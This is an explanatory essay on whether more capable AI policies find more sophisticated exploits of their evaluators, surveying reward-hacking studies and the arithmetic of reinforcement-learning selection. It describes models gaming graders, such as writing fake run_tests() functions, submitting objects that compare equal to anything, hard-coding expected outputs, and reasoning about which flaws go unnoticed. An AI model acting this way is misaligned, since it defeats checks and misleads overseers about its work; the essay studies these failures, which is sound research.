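# Do stronger AI policies find more sophisticated exploits of their evaluators?

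## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reward hacking happens when a trained system earns a high score without producing the result its designers wanted. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Developers train on user ratings to get helpful answers, and on whether code passes tests to get working code. A system can raise the rating or pass the tests in ways that help nobody. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues reported a collection of around 60 such cases in *Specification gaming* (2020). Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the early cases as simple tricks played on simple measures. They may have been simple because of how training works, in which case exploits should stay simple as models improve, or only because the early models were weak.

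The standard example of a simple trick on a human judge involves a simulated robot claw. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots from human judgments of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it placed its claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped it. OpenAI described this in a post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Later writers often cite the accompanying paper instead, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which does not mention the claw.

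The paper explains the training that produced this behavior. A rater sees two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The paid raters took three to five seconds on average, and their instructions for the robot tasks were to judge only events they saw in the clip. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the robot's controller is trained to raise the predicted score. Nothing in this process requires the controller to represent a camera or a rater. Most likely the arm drifted into line with the ball by chance, a rater preferred that clip, the predicted score for such positions went up, and the controller produced more of them. Blind selection is training of this sort, which favors whatever scored well without representing why it scored well.

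### Policies, evaluators and two kinds of reward

The policy is the model being trained. Its capability is the best it can do, regardless of what the scoring favors. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score. It can be a human rater, a judge in a debate, an automatic grader such as a test suite, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues used, a reward model trained on the raters' preferences scores the policy.

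The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The gold reward is a better measure of what people wanted, and training does not optimize it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the gap with a household robot. The owner values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at one point each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1, while a robot that cleans only the other two rooms earns 0 and 2, so the proxy ranks the worse cleaner higher. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that, when all policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or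 one of them is constant. So for practically any real evaluator, there are policies that gain proxy reward and lose gold reward, but it is uncertain which of them training will reach.

An exploit is behavior that raises the proxy reward without producing the intended result. In RLHF, exploits can arise because the rater misjudges what the robot did, as with the claw, or because the reward model mispredicts the rater's judgment. Christiano and colleagues saw the second kind of error when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

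Nobody can observe the gold reward directly at any scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of the human to provide a substitute gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Overoptimization is this later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

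Gao and colleagues applied the pressure through reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and through best-of-n, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, in nats, to measure how far each method moved the outputs from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance for a similar effect, so KL distance isn't a suitable measure for comparing the two methods.

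### Four quantities that people run together

"Reward hacking gets worse as models get stronger" can mean four things. Exploits may become more frequent, reduce gold reward by more, or become more sophisticated. Or the policy may get better at evaluator modeling, which means predicting what its evaluator will accept, including wrong work.

The sophistication of exploits, their frequency and their effect on scores can vary separately. Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed results on whether they hack more often. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long tasks and compared their scores on tests they could see with their scores on tests they could not. Stronger models tended to have a smaller gap between the two. This suggests that exploits inflated their visible scores less, but they could still have used a few intricate exploits.

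The harm from an exploit can also rise sharply while the exploit stays simple. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes to control a car merging onto a simulated highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller policies merged, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Stopping a car is a very simple exploit, yet only the larger policies used it.

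Of the four, evaluator modeling is the easiest to wrongly infer from behavior. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems using a test suite with known holes. At training step 40, one model answered a sorting problem by submitting an object that compares equal to anything, and its written reasoning treated this as a legitimate solution. At step 140, the model submitted the same exploit and received the same proxy reward, but it wrote that the exploit did not sort the list and that the tests would accept it anyway. This example shows that the exploit alone is not enough to infer evaluator modeling, though it cannot establish how common the pattern is.

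### Marks of a sophisticated exploit

A simple exploit takes one easy change, works on many inputs, and needs no knowledge of the particular evaluator. In language models, the usual examples are making answers longer or more confident. Sophistication is harder to define, but three observable signs help identify it.

One measure of sophistication is the number of dependent steps, meaning steps that earn nothing unless the others succeed. Researchers can vary this on purpose. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a machine where a file held the solution, at six levels of concealment that ran from open access to an encrypted file deep in a crowded directory tree. The average hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none at any harder level, so counting hacks only at the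 easiest level would have made them look like the most dangerous kind of cheat. Difficulty also matters during training. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, either directly or one, two or three steps removed. The model took longer to exploit the indirect leaks, but it eventually reached nearly full reward on all of them. However, the researchers had planted the leaks, and even the most indirect were only three steps removed from the answer.

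Another sign of sophistication is that an exploit fits one particular evaluator. A confident tone appeals to many raters, whereas an object that passes every equality check fails against a grader that reads the code. The claw meets this criterion because its position only worked from one camera angle, although it is plainly a simple trick by the other criteria. The policy needed no knowledge of the camera, because training on the raters' choices fitted the claw's position to that angle. Fit in the finished behavior is therefore weak evidence that the policy represents its evaluator. The evidence would be much stronger if a policy trained on one camera angle moved the claw to suit a new angle without further training.

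The last mark of a sophisticated exploit is that it still works on a more careful evaluator. The claw's exploit did badly on this, because OpenAI dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for the raters to judge. An exploit that still worked with the lines in place would have been more sophisticated. Comparing policies this way is only fair if every policy is tested against the same improved evaluator.

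### Two hypotheses

The simplicity hypothesis holds that blind selection keeps finding simple tricks however capable the policy is. Training can reinforce only behavior that the policy already produces occasionally. A trick that takes one change appears often and earns reward on many inputs, so training reinforces it early and often. An exploit with five dependent steps earns no reward until the policy completes all five, which seldom happens by chance (the discussion of the mechanics of selection covers the arithmetic). Making the policy more capable doesn't remove the evaluator's easy errors, and exploiting them earns as much reward as before.

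A recent case supports the idea that highly capable models can find simple exploits. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT, which were among the most capable systems in the world, began to mention goblins and gremlins in 2026. According to OpenAI, a reward model intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Models trained on it exploited this by mentioning them more often, and OpenAI then used their outputs to fine-tune new models.

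The capability hypothesis holds that early policies used crude tricks because they were too weak to find much else. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. Some evidence links the crudest tricks to weaker models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture active manipulation of the proxy, because their models were not powerful enough for it, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were. The LessWrong post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* argues that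 older exploits were accidents, either simple or slow to learn, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then carry out exploits of several steps. The main evidence is incidents with coding and research agents since 2024.

A clean test would use a more capable policy while keeping the training method, the amount of training and the evaluator the same. The hypotheses predict different results for such a test.

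| What researchers would measure | Simplicity hypothesis | Capability hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Stay at one or two | Increase |
| Fit to the evaluator | Stays loose; the same tricks work on other evaluators | Tightens; exploits transfer less well |
| Survival under a more careful evaluator | Stays low | Rises |
| Evaluator modeling | May improve, but exploits do not depend on it | Improves, and exploits come to depend on it |
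| Frequency | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Cost in gold reward | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The last two rows are open because a better policy is also better at the honest task. Pan and colleagues saw this in the video game Riverraid, where they rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger policies typically flew more skillfully and did better on both measures. Their highway result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The exploit takes only one step, which favors the simplicity hypothesis if sophistication is counted by steps, but only larger, more capable policies found it.

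Testing the two hypotheses also requires an evaluator that gives simple tricks little reward. If a simple trick already earns the full proxy reward, training gives a capable policy no extra reward for a more sophisticated one, so both hypotheses predict the simple trick. For the claw, suitable evaluators are raters who can see the white lines that indicate depth. With these raters, the simplicity hypothesis predicts that the robot will either find another single misleading pose or actually pick up the ball. The capability hypothesis predicts that a strong enough policy would find a sequence of movements that looks like a grasp even with the lines visible.

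## How reward training finds an exploit, and where policy ability enters

Raters can reward a convincing fake grasp only after a robot has made one. The same limit applies to language models. Developers train them by repeating a cycle in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

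### One training step

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 such training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setup, the prompt mentions a function, run_tests(), that will check the solution, but doesn't show it. The model can therefore write its own run_tests(), which the grader runs. An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own run_tests(), so a fake test function earns as much as a correct solution.

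Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to one of these problems. Fifteen compile but fail, and one passes by supplying a fake test function. The average reward is about 0.69. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method Deng and colleagues used, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The exploit then has an advantage of about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 answers had earned the full reward, each of those eight would have had an advantage of only 1, so GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. The calculation uses only the scores, so a correct solution would have received the same advantage as the fake.

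The general rule is called the policy gradient. For a prompt x, answers y and a policy π, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

E over y ~ π of [ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which y becomes more likely fastest. The average runs over answers that the policy itself draws. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from a fixed outside source. An answer that the policy never draws adds nothing to the update, however highly the evaluator would have scored it. So training never reinforces an exploit that the policy never samples.

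However, a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing an exploit on a problem where it is easy to find can make the policy try it on problems where it never had before. Deng and colleagues included this effect in a simulator that they fitted to their runs. The policy still has to produce some version of the exploit on at least one problem first.

### How long an exploit takes to turn up

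If an exploit has five dependent steps and a policy gets each one right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier ones succeeded, it completes all five with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 episodes on average. A policy that gets each step right with probability 0.6 completes them about once in 13 episodes. The evaluator and the update rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often each policy samples the full exploit.

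The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 answers. If an exploit's probability stayed at one in 100,000 per answer, more than half of runs that long would never produce it. If the probability were one in 13, a group of 64 answers to a single prompt would contain about five instances of it.

Greater ability also makes complex exploits more frequent by a much larger factor than simple ones. Raising the probability of producing each step from 0.1 to 0.6 makes a one-step trick six times as frequent and the five-step exploit nearly 7,800 times as frequent. The weaker policy produces the one-step trick 10,000 times as often as the five-step exploit, while the stronger policy produces it only about eight times as often. This is the main theoretical reason to expect ability to affect what kind of exploit training finds, as well as how soon it finds one.

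Sampling more answers per prompt can partly make up for a weak policy. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack, and found that more answers per prompt can make it earlier. The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset, since some policies that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach it. The waiting time limits how soon an exploit first appears, but what happens afterwards depends on the rest of the training setup. For instance, training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, perhaps because correct answers become rare once only hard problems remain and so compete less with the exploit.

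The five-step example also assumes that the first four steps earn no reward by themselves. If each step earned a little reward, training could reinforce the first, then the second, and so on, and even the weaker policy would find each new step about once in ten tries. Blind selection can build complicated strategies this way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes David Silver's explanation of how DeepMind's Go programs came to play moves that no human had considered. In his account, self-play training accumulates millions of "micro discoveries". AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. Go suits this process because a slightly better move wins slightly more games, though AlphaGo Zero also searches ahead through possible moves,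 so it isn't a pure case of blind selection. Whether an exploit has intermediate steps that earn reward depends on the evaluator. A grader that awards a point for each test passed is more likely to reward such steps than one that gives points only when every test passes.

### What training settles on under a KL penalty

Developers often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. The objective is then the expected reward minus β times the KL distance between the policy π and the starting policy π₀. A larger β means a stronger penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

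π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, a small change in the probability of any answer must leave the objective unchanged, which gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, with λ a constant that keeps the total probability at one. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

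Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty as a Bayesian posterior. The starting policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence, where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. With it, an exploit's final probability depends on both its reward and how likely the policy was to produce it before training. A stronger policy changes that initial probability.

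Suppose a simple trick has a prior of 0.1 and a reward of 1, while an elaborate exploit takes five steps with a prior of 0.1 each, for a total prior of 0.00001, and has a reward of 2. The two are equally likely after training when β equals the difference in reward divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of priors, which is 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.11. At any larger β, the simple trick is more likely. If a stronger policy raises the prior of the elaborate exploit to 0.01, or about 0.4 per step, the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.43. The elaborate exploit therefore overtakes the simple trick under a penalty about four times as strong.

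| β | Weaker policy (elaborate prior 0.00001) | Stronger policy (elaborate prior 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simple trick about 1,350 times likelier | Simple trick about 1.4 times likelier |
| 0.2 | Simple trick about 67 times likelier | Elaborate exploit about 15 times likelier |
| 0.1 | Elaborate exploit about 2 times likelier | Elaborate exploit about 2,200 times likelier |

At a β of 0.2, the same training against the same evaluator leads the two policies to different exploits. This result assumes that the elaborate exploit earns more reward. If both exploits earned 1, the factor exp(r/β) would be the same for each, and under the stronger policy the simple trick would remain ten times more likely than the elaborate one at every β.

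The formula also describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. In the last row, the weaker policy should end up favoring the elaborate exploit, but a run as long as those in *SimHack* would probably not sample it even once at its starting probability. Practical methods depart from the formula in other ways too. In a small test problem in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), two ways of estimating the penalty's gradient brought the policy no closer to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL distance, and doubts that the Bayesian result holds for early stopping. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing how priors and rewards trade off than for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

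### The case that exploits stay simple

Both sides deduce their arguments from these formulas and small examples, not from data on whether exploits have become more sophisticated.

One argument that exploits will stay simple is that training reinforces the likeliest exploit first. The policy gradient's average push toward an answer is the answer's probability times its advantage. In the example above, if all other answers earn no reward, the first update pushes the simple trick almost 5,000 times as hard as the elaborate exploit, even though the elaborate exploit earns twice the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of GRPO, describes training without noise as "pure selection", in which probability shifts from below-average to above-average kinds of answer.

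Shenfeld and colleagues give this argument its best formal support. They prove that, when the reward is either 0 or 1 and certain technical conditions hold, policy-gradient training ends at the successful policy with the smallest KL distance from its starting point, even without a KL penalty. When the model can represent it, that policy is the starting policy with all the failures removed. So a simple trick that was 10,000 times as common as an elaborate exploit before training is still 10,000 times as common afterwards. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, reinforcement learning also stayed closer to the starting point than ordinary supervised training did. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the experiments did not examine exploits.

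Under the theorem, though, training favors exploits near the starting policy, and these are not necessarily simple. For the stronger policy in the waiting-time example, the ratio starts at about eight to one, so training that preserves it would leave a fair number of elaborate exploits. If earlier training has taught a model to avoid an obvious trick, a more roundabout one may be closer to the starting policy.

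*SimHack* also describes a case where a rare exploit overtook a more common one. In its second setup, the prompt shows some example tests, and passing those alone earns the full reward. At first, most answers that exploited this were wrong attempts at a real solution that happened to pass the examples. Answers that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate, probably because hard-coding works across problems, whereas a faulty algorithm passes only where it happens to fit the examples. One hard-coded answer, for a problem about coloring a grid, returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. This result counts against the claim that the most likely exploit always wins out, but hardly against the claim that training favors simple exploits, since hard-coding is about as simple as an exploit can be.

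Another argument is that once a simple trick earns the full reward, nothing favors a more elaborate exploit, because every answer in a group has the same score and every advantage is zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers and the constant depends on the model and the answer length. So the policy learns very little from a prompt when the rewards barely vary, even if much better answers exist.

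This can trap a policy in a simple trick even when an elaborate exploit would earn more. If a policy earns 1 from the trick almost every time and 2 from an elaborate exploit once in 100,000 answers, σ is only about 0.003. If a stronger policy finds the elaborate exploit once in 100 answers, σ is about 0.1, which gives training a much stronger signal. *SAGE* (2025) describes this problem in agents that learn to rewrite search queries. Copying the original query already earned a high reward, so the agents quickly settled on copying and stopped exploring. The researchers had to add a penalty for it.

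How far this argument applies depends on the evaluator. A test suite has a maximum score, but a reward model usually doesn't. Some other answer therefore nearly always scores higher, and a policy that samples it can keep improving its score.

Noise in the ratings is another reason to expect simple exploits, because it hides small gains. Suppose an elaborate exploit beats the simple trick by a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 800 ratings of each. The policy that completes five steps once in 100,000 episodes needs about 80 million episodes to produce 800 examples. The policy that completes them once in 13 needs only about 10,000, so this argument too is weaker when the policy produces elaborate exploits more often. Training can also reinforce an advantage before it is statistically significant. Noise that is unrelated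 to the answer leaves the average update unchanged, so it slows the learning of a small advantage without preventing it.

### The case that exploits become more sophisticated

The waiting-time example is the first argument on this side, since a better policy proposes elaborate exploits that a weaker one almost never samples. When success requires five steps in a row, raising the chance of each step from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the overall chance from 1% to 17%. This would help explain why Pan and colleagues found thresholds of capability at which an agent's behavior changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. It can't explain their highway exploit, which takes only one step.

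The argument's weak point is that ability also improves honest proposals. Suppose the honest solution takes eight steps and the exploit five, with the same chance of success at each step. A policy with a 0.1 chance per step samples the exploit 1,000 times as often as the honest solution, while a stronger policy with a 0.6 chance samples it less than five times as often. If both solutions earn the full reward, training reinforces honest work far more often in the stronger policy. That policy could therefore exploit its evaluator less often, but in more elaborate ways.

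Developers also change the evaluator, usually closing any simple exploit they notice, so only the exploits they miss keep earning reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that penalizing misbehavior therefore rewards subtler misbehavior, and that supervisors will find it hard to tell whether a later policy behaves better or has learned which misbehavior goes unnoticed. Repeated patching can select for subtle exploits without any insight on the policy's part, just as training selected the crude ones.

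Patching one exploit leads to another only if the policy can produce the next one. In the KL example with a β of 0.5, suppose developers cut the reward for the simple trick to zero, so that only the elaborate exploit earns any reward. At the optimum, the stronger policy uses the elaborate exploit, which is harder to catch, in about 36% of its answers. The weaker policy uses it in about 0.05%, so the patch practically ends exploitation in that policy.

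The next exploit may be just as simple as the last, though. The penalty in *SAGE* applies only when the new query is identical to the original, so changing a single word avoids it. An evaluator with many easy errors may need many patches before only difficult exploits remain. The formulas don't predict how quickly real graders run out of easy errors, so this has to be measured.

The argument furthest from blind selection is about policies that reason before they answer. Such a policy can consider several approaches within one episode, predict which ones the evaluator will accept, and submit only the most promising. Ngo and colleagues expect this from policies with situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances when choosing actions. These policies could reason about flaws in their feedback and exploit them only where they predict that nobody will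 notice. Their position paper presents this as a hypothesis.

Searching within an episode greatly shortens the wait for an exploit. If the weaker policy, with its 0.1 chance at each of five steps, can try each step up to ten times and recognize when it has worked, its chance per step rises to about 0.65. It then completes the exploit about once in nine episodes instead of once in 100,000. Training can then reinforce the habit of searching along with the exploit. A policy with that habit might find a new exploit after a patch without further training.

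That calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the policy can recognize a successful step. An agent that can run the tests gets this information directly. A policy that writes an essay for a human rater gets no feedback until the episode ends, so it would have to predict the rater's reaction, and its search could be only as good as those predictions. This kind of search also doesn't favor elaborate exploits for their own sake, since it can stop at any easy trick that still earns the full reward.

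## Stronger policies against learned reward models

In a 2022 study of reward models, Gao and colleagues ran a small side experiment that kept the evaluator fixed and changed only the size of the policy. Later researchers have relied on its result.

### A reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They collected 100,000 comparisons by having a policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts and counting the answer with the higher score from this gold model as preferred. They held back 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

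The policies were GPT-3 models that had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. After optimization, Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

### Where the two curves peak

Two short formulas in d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, fit the gold scores well. The coefficient α sets how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization becomes less effective. Each method has its own α and β, and both can change with the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

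| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back at its starting level | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

Under best-of-n, the whole gain disappears when d reaches twice its value at the peak, which is four times the peak's KL distance. Under reinforcement learning, it disappears at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

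The earlier formula for the KL distance of best-of-n depends only on n. Let F be the share of single draws that score below a given answer. Taking the best of n makes that answer n · F^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F. Among winners, log F averages −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, the distance is 5.9 nats, which corresponds to a d of about 2.43.

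Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a run with n up to 60,000. The formula predicted the gold scores well over the new range. Although the largest n was 60 times higher, the KL distance only rose to 10 nats and d to 3.16. Best-of-n therefore stays quite close to the starting policy even when n is large, and an exploit that the policy produces once in a million answers will rarely appear among 60,000.

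Larger proxies withstood optimization better. For reinforcement learning, as proxy size increased, α stayed nearly constant and β fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came after more optimization. More preference data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the law into four types.

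In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus noise, so selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. If the gold reward X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). With equal variances, the expected gold gain is half the proxy gain. The expected gold reward still never falls as the proxy rises, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot produce the downturn in the curves.

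Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In data like these, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the β term, and hence of the falling gold score.

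Unlike these types, adversarial Goodhart requires the policy to know something about its evaluator, because the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Under the capability hypothesis, strong policies should show this type, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so.

### Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, so the larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

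Gao and colleagues treat the proxy-gold gap, the difference between predicted and actual reward, as an indication of how far a policy exploits the proxy. By that measure, a policy five times as large did not exploit the proxy more. It also moved a shorter KL distance from its starting point in the same number of training steps. One explanation they suggest, based on the Bayesian interpretation of reward training, is that a larger starting policy may be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations.

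They describe this part of their work as brief and say that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. The choice of evaluator limits what the results can show about sophistication at least as much. A 12-million-parameter reward model probably makes many easy errors, so neither policy had much need for elaborate exploits. The 3-billion-parameter proxy is a better test, though it is still a reward model judged against a somewhat larger one. The setup also leaves out the gold labeler's own mistakes, so it can't show whether stronger policies are better at misleading people.

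### Larger agents that did worse

Pan and colleagues got a much less reassuring result the same year. They built nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments: traffic control, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose monitoring and the video game Riverraid. They measured capability mainly by the size of the policy's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at some threshold, and the policy's behavior visibly changed. For example, the larger highway policies stopped merging.

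They also varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, giving the policy finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly.

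The COVID environment also shows that a falling true reward doesn't always mean the policy has tricked its evaluator. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger policy tightened social distancing early, while few people were in intensive care, and so kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness may provoke unrest, but the larger policy was better at the task it was given. Acting before illness is visible arguably takes more foresight than the smaller policy showed, but it doesn't require knowing the evaluator's errors.

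Both results can hold because the two studies compared policies at different points. Gao and colleagues compared theirs at equal KL distances from their own starting points, and both policies were already competent writers. Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and compared them at the end of training, and size affected whether a policy learned a behavior at all. A policy that reaches the same peak as another at the same KL distance could still end up worse if training eventually moves it further past that peak.

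The proxies also failed in different ways. Pan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with one deliberate flaw in each. In the highway case, the policy that best satisfies the proxy leaves a car stuck on the ramp, so better optimization eventually produces that behavior. A learned reward model is more likely to have many small errors spread over ordinary answers, which policies of either size can find. A sudden threshold is much more likely when there is one large error just beyond what a weak policy can find than when errors are everywhere.

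### Smaller models and answer length

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a third pattern, in which larger models overoptimized less. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three training objectives and seven penalty strengths. The gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once. With one objective, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization.

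These methods define a reward from the policy itself, as how much likelier training has made an answer, on a logarithmic scale. To measure reliance on length, the researchers regressed this reward on answer length for new prompts. Length explained much more of the variation in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The researchers hypothesize that a model relies on simple features when it has limited capacity or limited freedom to move away from its starting point.

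This is the most direct evidence from the period that weak models tend to use simple exploits. But in these methods, a larger policy also has a larger implicit reward model, so the experiment changes both the policy and the evaluator. With a correction for length, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized, perhaps even more, so length was not the only cause. The experiment also doesn't show whether the larger models, which depended less on length, relied instead on subtler exploits, a collection of other simple ones, or real quality.

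These three studies date from 2022 and 2024, and their largest language model had 6.9 billion parameters.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work doesn't vary policy size. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a single policy with 410 million parameters and justified the choice partly by the earlier finding that policy size didn't change the shape of the overoptimization curve, though that finding came from a brief comparison of two models.

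Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the synthetic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 but drew every answer from one 4-billion-parameter policy. Their theory predicts that the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance, so further optimization helps only until the information in the comparisons runs out. The best gold scores in their experiments closely followed √(log M). These results are informative about how much data a proxy needs, but they don't directly test the effect of a stronger policy.

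Two studies from 2026 vary policy size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. A judge with 4 billion parameters chose the better of two stories, and training made the policy more likely to write the chosen one. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others, called Thinking judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

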